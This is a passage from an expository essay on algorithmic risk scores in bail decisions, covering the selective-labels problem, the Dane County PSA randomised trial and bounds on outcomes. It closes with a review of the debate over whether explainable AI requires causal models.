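Those figures depend on differences between judges and on estimated outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed. To simulate releasing these defendants, the researchers had to fill in outcomes from released defendants with similar records. If the jailed defendants were riskier in ways nobody had recorded, the benefits would be smaller. The researchers also tested the model by comparing judges, which avoids filling in outcomes but covers fewer possible release rules. Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed hearings, such as avoiding violent crime or racial inequality, and may look inaccurate when measured only by missed hearings. In the researchers' simulations, the model could also reduce violent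 crime and racial disparities.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assignment of judges as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the outcome only by influencing the decision. In the example above, the lenient judge releases 20 more people than her colleague and has six more failures. This suggests a failure rate of 30 per cent among defendants whom only she would release.

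The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. Researchers often use a weaker condition, *average monotonicity*, under which more lenient judges are, on balance, no less likely to release any given defendant. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses how even this weaker condition can fail when judges differ in their preferences, prior beliefs or reading of the evidence.

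For example, suppose 80 of every 100 defendants are safe and 20 would fail if released. One judge, who reads the evidence well, releases 72 safe defendants and six risky ones. Another releases 56 safe and ten risky ones. The first judge releases 12 more people but has four fewer failures, so the calculation gives a failure rate of −4/12, or −33 per cent. In real data, a less extreme violation might give a wrong but plausible number, which would be harder to notice.

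Rambachan also estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### Randomising who sees the score

Dane County tested a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a randomised trial between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. The PSA uses a defendant's age and nine factors from their criminal history to rate their risk of failing to appear and of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of new violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released, or a *signature bond*, which requires no payment. The commissioner can ignore the recommendation.

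The trial randomised whether the commissioner saw the score, not the bail decision itself. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival and the commissioner received the score only in even-numbered cases. The prosecution and defence could also see the score in those cases.

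Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, around 40 per cent of all cases in the trial. They compared the commissioners' decisions with the score's recommendations, which the county had calculated for everyone:

| Commissioner's decision | Score's recommendation | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
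| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the score made commissioners agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but hardly changed the share of people who had to pay bail, which was about a quarter whether or not commissioners saw it.

To find out whether decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. The first is a missed risk, when a commissioner gives a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves. The second is unnecessary bail, when a commissioner sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The court can observe missed risks, but not how people who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

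Randomisation nevertheless makes it possible to calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing the total. Suppose that, without the score, 75 of 100 defendants get signature bonds, of whom 15 misbehave and 60 do not. With the score, 70 of 100 get them, of whom 12 misbehave and 58 do not. The two groups should contain the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Two fewer of them received one with the score, so two more must have received unnecessary bail. Missed risks fell by three, from 15 to 12, so overall there was one fewer error per 100 cases.

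Whether one error fewer is an improvement depends on the cost of each kind. If ℓ is the cost of unnecessary bail relative to a missed risk, the total cost changes by

(change in missed risks) + ℓ × (change in unnecessary bail)

With ℓ = 1, this is −3 + 2 = −1, so the score helps. With ℓ = 2, it is −3 + 4 = +1, so the score does harm.

In the real data, showing commissioners the score did not significantly change either kind of error or their total, whether the outcome was failure to appear, new crime or new violent crime. Because the analysis used interim data, Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

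### Limits on what the trial could identify

The county never let the score decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits, or *bounds*, on how it would have compared with commissioners. When a commissioner gave a signature bond and the score recommended cash bail, the court saw how the defendant behaved and could tell which had been right. But in 89 of the 943 cases where commissioners did not see the score, they set cash bail although the score recommended a signature bond. Nobody saw how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond, so any of these cases could count for or against the score. The fewer such cases there are, the narrower the bounds, and data from the other half of the trial narrow them further.

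The bounds were narrow enough to show that the score alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary bail, especially on non-white defendants. For failure to appear, the data favoured commissioners if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed risk. For new violent crime, the data favoured them even if unnecessary bail is considered only 0.35 times as bad. The data did not clearly favour the score alone at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

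The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open large language model, and asked it to choose between a signature bond and cash bail. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than commissioners did. Llama 3 had no access to what people said at the hearings, so the test does not show how a newer model with fuller information would perform.

The method assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. At the hearing that PBS Wisconsin described, the commissioner said that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". A defendant who hears that he was scored as a good risk might behave differently as a result. The commissioner could also order monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis did not include. If the score changed those orders, it could have affected behaviour without changing the bail decision.

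Commissioners may also apply what they learn from the score to cases where they do not see it, which would make the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses Dane County's cases and simulated judges to study how such reactions to a trial's design can distort its results. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce the influence of one case on another.

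### Why better predictions might not have helped

The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found that the score changed decisions but did not significantly change outcomes. Among defendants rated 5 for new criminal activity, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when he did not. Most of this drop was offset by more frequent use of bail of $500 or less. Among all defendants, 28 per cent of the group with the score and 27 per cent of the group without it were involved in new criminal activity, which was not a significant difference. Time in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

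One of two tentative explanations from Griffin and colleagues is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. But this comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended. If commissioners kept the most dangerous high-scoring defendants in jail, the score would look less accurate than it was.

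The other explanation is that the choice of bail had little effect on defendants' behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The other 95 per cent would behave the same way under either decision, so even a perfect prediction of their behaviour could not have led to better behaviour.

This also affects which decisions count as correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if he would also have misbehaved on bail. They acknowledge this limitation and note that considering both potential outcomes would require stronger assumptions. A commissioner who wants to prevent misconduct needs to know each defendant's risk under both decisions, but the PSA predicts it only for release without cash bail.

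### When outcomes can correct the stated reasons

The PSA is a readable points formula, so a court can state exactly which factors raised someone's score. But outcomes from released defendants may give the wrong answer about whether these factors indicate a higher risk among all defendants.

Suppose 100 defendants have missed a hearing before. The judge releases only the 20 who had a good excuse, such as being in hospital, and two of them (10 per cent) fail to appear again. Of the released defendants who have never missed a hearing, 15 per cent fail to appear. A model trained on these outcomes will treat a missed hearing as a sign of low risk. Its explanation will be faithful to the model, and new outcomes will keep supporting this pattern as long as the judge uses the same rule. But if 40 of the 80 jailed defendants would also have failed to appear, the true rate for people who have missed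 a hearing is 42 per cent.

The court could discover the error if it recorded the excuses and sometimes released people who had no excuse, because it could then weight the outcomes correctly. It could also release a few of the 80 at random. Either method would correct the explanation only because the court would know how it selected the people it observed. Even then, the outcomes would show only that people who have missed a hearing are a higher risk, not that missing one hearing causes them to miss another.

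Randomising access to a score, as Dane County did, does not provide this information. It shows whether the score changes decisions and outcomes, but commissioners still choose who gets a signature bond, for reasons that may be missing from the data. *Triage Score* (2026) reports a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, whose researchers also observed all the information judges had when deciding. This makes the assumption of no hidden confounding in their model of those decisions more plausible. Under that assumption, they can identify the expected value of decisions made by judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone, instead of only bounding the last.

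### Randomisation and its alternatives

A court that released defendants at random would learn the most, but it would also jail some people and endanger others by chance. A defendant's freedom already depends partly on chance in courts that assign cases to judges at random. Randomising advice is easier to defend than randomising release because an official still makes every decision. In Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science*, Greiner argues that judges and lawyers should rely more on randomised trials and less on personal experience, as medicine came to do during the twentieth century.

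Randomised advice can still affect people's lives. Among Dane County defendants rated 5 for new criminal activity, 13 more in every 100 had to pay for their release if the commissioner saw the score. Randomising is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the advice helps, but only if the court waits to find out before using it in every case. Dane County did not wait to find out. The researchers still planned to follow defendants for another two years when the county began providing the score in all eligible cases in January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

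Where randomisation is unacceptable, researchers can calculate bounds on the failure rate from ordinary records. In the example with types A and B, the judge jailed ten people of type A and 70 of type B. Releasing everyone would lead to 21 failures if none of those jailed would have failed, and 101 if all of them would have. The overall failure rate is therefore between 10.5 and 50.5 per cent. The rate is between 9 and 19 per cent for type A and between 12 and 82 per cent for type B, so without further assumptions researchers cannot tell from the records which type is riskier.

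Suppose experts assume that jailed defendants would fail at least as often as released defendants of the same type, but no more than twice as often. The failure rate is then 10 to 11 per cent for type A and 40 to 68 per cent for type B. With equal numbers of each type, being type B raises a person's predicted risk above the average by 14.5 to 29 percentage points. If the experts' assumption is right, the court can now truthfully say that earlier convictions indicate a higher risk, but it should give a range for how much. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach for models with many features by limiting how much average outcomes can differ between the people selected and those not selected.

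*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies similar ideas to the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to different groups. If judges use information that is missing from the data, the method gives bounds on the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, though only for certain measures of error. It gives exact answers if the recorded traits account for judges' release decisions and everyone has some chance of release.

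Bounds can also guide changes to a score that is already in use. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the Dane County trial to look for better versions of the PSA's scoring and recommendation rules. The existing formula always gives the same recommendation for the same inputs, so the data do not show how commissioners would respond to a different one. The method therefore changes the existing rule only where the new one should do at least as well in the worst case consistent with the data and the method's assumptions. This protects defendants from some bad guesses, but it can leave a poor rule in place because there is too little evidence to change it.

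## Does every explanation need a causal model?

A court can state exactly which factors raised a defendant's bail score without knowing what causes people to miss hearings. Karimi (2026), who also worked on the recourse methods for refused loan applicants, argues in *Position* that explainable AI is "causality in disguise", which seems to leave no room for such explanations. The field has so many competing methods that researchers now write surveys of its surveys, and many blame this on the lack of a correct answer to judge explanations against. Karimi replies that the true causal model gives a correct answer, although it is hard to find.

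### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi sorts the questions that XAI methods address into six and matches them to Pearl's three levels:

| Subject | Questions | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate the data? | Association |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
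| Decision | Why did the model make this decision? Why would it have differed for a different input? | Counterfactual |

An answer counts as "accurate and complete" if it coincides exactly with the answer that the true structural causal model gives.

The first theorem is that anyone who has the true model can answer all six questions, provided the model has no loops or hidden confounders. The model's equations and the distribution of the unobserved factors together determine how often each combination of values occurs, what any intervention would do, and what would have happened to any individual had circumstances been different.

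The second theorem is that a model gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions if it differs from the true one in even one equation, or in the distribution of its unobserved factors.

### How much is left to prove

The second theorem assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. So if M is the true model and M̂ is a different one, Q(M̂) ≠ Q(M) for at least one question Q. Q(M) is the correct answer by definition, so Q(M̂) is wrong. This completes the proof, which does not depend on what an explanation is. The same argument would show that only the correct railway timetable answers every question about trains correctly, if we assume that any two different timetables give different answers to at least one question.

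The assumption itself is doubtful. On the invented hospital ward, recovery followed the equation Y = 2T − S + U. If we replace U with a factor W that is always half as large, the equation becomes Y = 2T − S + 2W. This changes the equation and the distribution of the unobserved factor, but the predictions, effects and counterfactuals stay the same. If Karimi's second question requires identifying the underlying factors and equations themselves, as the full proof suggests, any different model is a wrong answer by definition. If it requires only knowing what these factors do, the two models give the same answers to all six questions and the assumption is false. Karimi checks the assumption for graphs that differ in the direction of an arrow, which an intervention can reveal, but these two models have the same graph.

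Even if we grant the assumption, the theorem shows only that a wrong model fails on at least one question, where any deviation counts as a failure. In the diagnosis example, a model that sets emphysema's chance of causing chest pain at 11 per cent instead of 10 fails this test but still ranks angina first.

Karimi tries to show more in the full proof, arguing that records alone cannot answer any of the six questions. But the proof compares having the true causal model with having none, so it does not show what happens when the model is slightly wrong.

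### A model of the world or of the network

The argument is least convincing when the question is how a model turns inputs into outputs. The proof treats a network's output like a patient's recovery in hospital records, and so allows for a hidden confounder that affects both input and output, or for the output having caused the input. As Janzing and colleagues pointed out, neither can happen when an analyst sets the inputs herself and runs the program. The invented phone company's model has two inputs with two possible values each, so she can find its output for every possible input in four runs, without knowing whether moving house causes missed bills.

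Karimi separates two kinds of causal model. Questions about the data need a causal model of the world, while questions about a network need one of the network, whose variables are its layers and outputs. But the theorems refer to a single true model of the process that generated the data, and the proof switches between the two kinds.

Anyone with access to a network already has its causal model, because the code lists every calculation. Karimi describes *mechanistic interpretability*, research that traces these calculations, as a successful example of exact causal discovery. But nobody can follow billions of steps, so researchers have to group them into a few variables that people understand.

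The last question, about a different input, can be about either the network or the world. When a lender refuses a loan applicant, its program alone shows which salary entry would have led to acceptance, but working out how large a pay rise she needs also requires a causal model of her finances. Both answers are correct, so the lender has to make clear which one it is giving her.

### An ideal and its approximations

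Karimi anticipates the objection that the theorems are circular, and replies that they define an ideal. Karimi compares this ideal to the Bayes optimal classifier, which would make the fewest possible errors from the given inputs. Nobody has this classifier in practice, but researchers find it useful to define the limit they are trying to approach.

A definition can be useful without proving anything. But when two causal models fit all ordinary records equally well, developers can't choose between them by counting errors on new cases, as they can with classifiers. Somebody has to intervene, as the protein researchers did when they reduced Erk. Karimi hopes that a causal ground truth will let the field measure its progress, but researchers rarely have one outside simulations and laboratories.

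Karimi also concedes that this approach replaces one hard problem with another, learning a causal graph from data, but considers it better to tackle that problem openly. In the meantime, developers should build approximate models from what experts know, test how sensitive the explanations are to errors, and let users correct them. The main argument for doing so is that when circumstances change, usually only one causal mechanism changes. If the invented pneumonia hospital starts sending asthmatics home, that changes who gets intensive care, but not how asthma or intensive care affects a patient. A causal model then needs one new equation, whereas the correlation between asthma and survival reverses.

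The theorems rule out every model except the exact one, so they do not support using approximate models. The evidence from the loan case is mixed. With the correct graph, approximate equations worked well when the method allowed for their uncertainty, but advice based on a single fitted set of equations often failed. Karimi lists the effect of such approximation errors on explanations as an open research question.

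Although the theorems are stricter, Karimi concludes that correlational explanations may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what its user wants to do.

### Stakes and speculation

Kern and colleagues, who write about decision algorithms rather than explanations, say the need for a causal approach depends mainly on the stakes. They consider a causal approach generally mandatory where decisions directly affect safety, health or legal outcomes. For routine decisions such as music recommendations, it is helpful but often unnecessary, although Spotify uses causal methods for business reasons. A causal approach may do harm where its assumptions are entirely speculative. For example, a company may credit a promotion with an entire increase in sales because it wrongly believes it has accounted for everything else that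 affects them.

These categories can overlap, since a medical decision may have high stakes and depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. Kern and colleagues say that in such cases the assumptions should be a "red flag" against using the system. This is stricter than Karimi's preference for imperfect causal models. But a hospital that rejects an algorithm still has to treat its patients, and its doctors also rely on causal assumptions they may be unable to verify. In the bail case, researchers could avoid some unverifiable assumptions by calculating bounds instead of a single answer.

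Hospital discharge, an example from Kern and colleagues, is an exception to their rule. They accept predictive associations there, despite the high stakes, because they assume that discharge typically doesn't change the course of the disease. That assumption is causal, and they want developers to state it. But it only rules out an arrow from discharge to the course of the disease, and a doctor can rely on it without knowing the rest of the causal graph.

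Whether an explanation needs a causal model depends more on its purpose than on the stakes. A defendant checking whether his bail score used the right number of past convictions has a great deal to lose, but he needs only a faithful account of the formula.

### Causes inside the model

Baron's (2023) philosophical argument in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* supports this separation. He agrees that people understand why something happened only if they have a true belief about its cause. But he studies only the inputs that led a model to its output and leaves aside the causes of default or disease.

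Baron uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a direct cause. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probabilities, while all the other variables stay fixed. A correct counterfactual explanation meets this condition because it names a change to the inputs that would have altered the output. If several inputs have to change together, Baron groups them into one variable and applies the same test. He therefore disagrees with the view that counterfactual explanations cannot provide causal understanding, because correct ones always identify at least one cause of the output, even if nobody has a causal model of the world.

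Counterfactual explanations may leave out some causes because they usually report only the smallest changes. Suppose a lender's model accepts white applicants who earn at least $62,000 and Black applicants who earn at least $64,000. Alex, who is Black, earns $61,000. The lender tells him that he would have got the loan with an income of $64,000, which is true but hides the role of race. Baron imagines a bank that deliberately measures changes so that a change of race always counts as larger than any other. Methods that suggest only feasible changes also leave race out. An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know about causes like race.

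Changing Alex's race alone would not get him the loan, but changing his race and raising his income to $62,000 would. Baron calls an input "part of a cause" if, like race here, it changes the output only in combination with others. This definition is too broad. The phone company's model does not use house moves, but changing both the house move and the missed bill changes its decision, so the move would count. Requiring every change in the combination to be necessary would exclude it. A search for the nearest profile already meets this requirement, because dropping an unnecessary change gives a nearer profile. So although preferring small changes makes the list of causes incomplete, it also keeps irrelevant inputs off the list.

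Baron proposes giving people two lists. One would be a searchable database of all causes and parts of causes, which they could use to contest the decision. The other would contain ordinary counterfactual explanations chosen for their practical use. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million possible groups of them to check, and Baron acknowledges that researchers would still have to show that this is feasible.

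### Explanations that guide action

Baron's second list has the same weakness seen in the loan case, because ordinary counterfactual explanations ignore the side effects of acting on them. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) focuses on explanations meant to guide action, which he argues need a causal model of the real situation. He accepts feature attributions as explanations of a model's behaviour.

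He adapts the loan example to show why. The lender accepts people for whom salary plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and people with savings above 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box at the bank. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a model fitted to the records might learn to accept anyone who has one. But advising an applicant to rent a box would be absurd, because renting one would not increase their savings. Savings of 45,001 guarantee the loan at any salary, because 5 × 45,001 = 225,005.

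The advice to rent a box is absurd only if the lender decides by salary and savings. If the fitted model decides, renting a box would work, at least until the lender retrained the model. Carloni and colleagues describe a similar distinction, which Zednik and Boelsen drew in 2022. A bank's model makes the decision itself, so they consider counterfactual explanations perfect guides to what would change it. A model that predicts diabetes only represents the patient's biology, so losing weight might lower the predicted risk without lowering the real one. "Perfect" is too strong even for the bank, since a pay rise can also change an applicant's savings or spending.

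Beckers also shows how an explanation can mislead someone who already qualifies. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 and made an initial deposit of 25,000. Her savings are 0.3 × 50,000 + 25,000 = 40,000, and her total is 250,000. The lender tells her that her salary and deposit are enough. She concludes that she can spend some of her savings and spends 20,000. This reduces her total to 150,000, and the lender refuses her.

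Beckers therefore wants explanations to state which variables people must leave alone, in this case savings. Leaving savings alone doesn't mean keeping them constant. In the original loan example, the pay rise was enough only because savings grew with it.

These distinctions disappear if no input affects any other, as many methods for counterfactual explanations assume. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a causal model with no randomness, so his argument shows what information good advice requires, but not how a lender could get it.

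### Explanations as hypotheses

Some researchers think explanations can come before causal knowledge, as a source of hypotheses that scientists can test by experiment. Carloni and colleagues found this view stated openly in only three of the 51 publications they reviewed. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe an engineering example in which researchers used Shapley values to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow. A program trained to target those structures then controlled the flow very effectively. The researchers could test the explanation by acting on it, which is much easier in a simulated or laboratory flow than in a hospital. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explanations can also create a false sense of understanding, so they too call for rigorous validation.

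Carloni and colleagues prefer to start from causality, although they acknowledge that this often requires untestable assumptions and that graphs with hundreds of variables are hard to read. Their review also covers work that defends non-causal explanations. In one pilot study, participants preferred causal explanations when shown as charts but liked them least when shown as text. But people's preferences do not show which explanations help them most.

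In *Position*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) trace the field's disagreements to unclear purposes. They compare explanations to statistics, such as averages, that summarise a complicated function. An average can be correct and still not answer a given question. Bordt and colleagues complain that research papers rarely discuss how explanations relate to people's questions about the world. On this view, researchers can calculate an explanation without a causal model of the world, but may need one to interpret it.

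### Mental models richer than graphs

Karimi also discusses the objection that structural causal models are too limited to represent how people reason. People understand physical events in terms of objects, forces and properties such as mass and friction. They ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. These questions are hard to express in a model with a fixed list of variables. For example, the family of a pneumonia patient who died at home may ask whether a reasonable doctor would have admitted her. An analyst with a good causal model can estimate her chance of survival under do(admission), but the model does not specify what a reasonable doctor would have done.

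One response is to add higher levels of description to structural causal models, but Karimi acknowledges that this research is unfinished and that critics may be right to want different tools. The objection limits the first theorem. If people ask questions that a structural causal model cannot express, even the true model is not enough to answer them. The broader idea that explanations are causal still stands, since beliefs about forces are also beliefs about causes, and Karimi presents structural causal models as one suitable framework among others.

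The experiments with causal diagrams suggested that people may also need a simpler explanation than the true model provides. Karimi likewise recommends limiting an explanation to causes that its user can understand and act on. Even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would not help people until somebody translated it into concepts they use.
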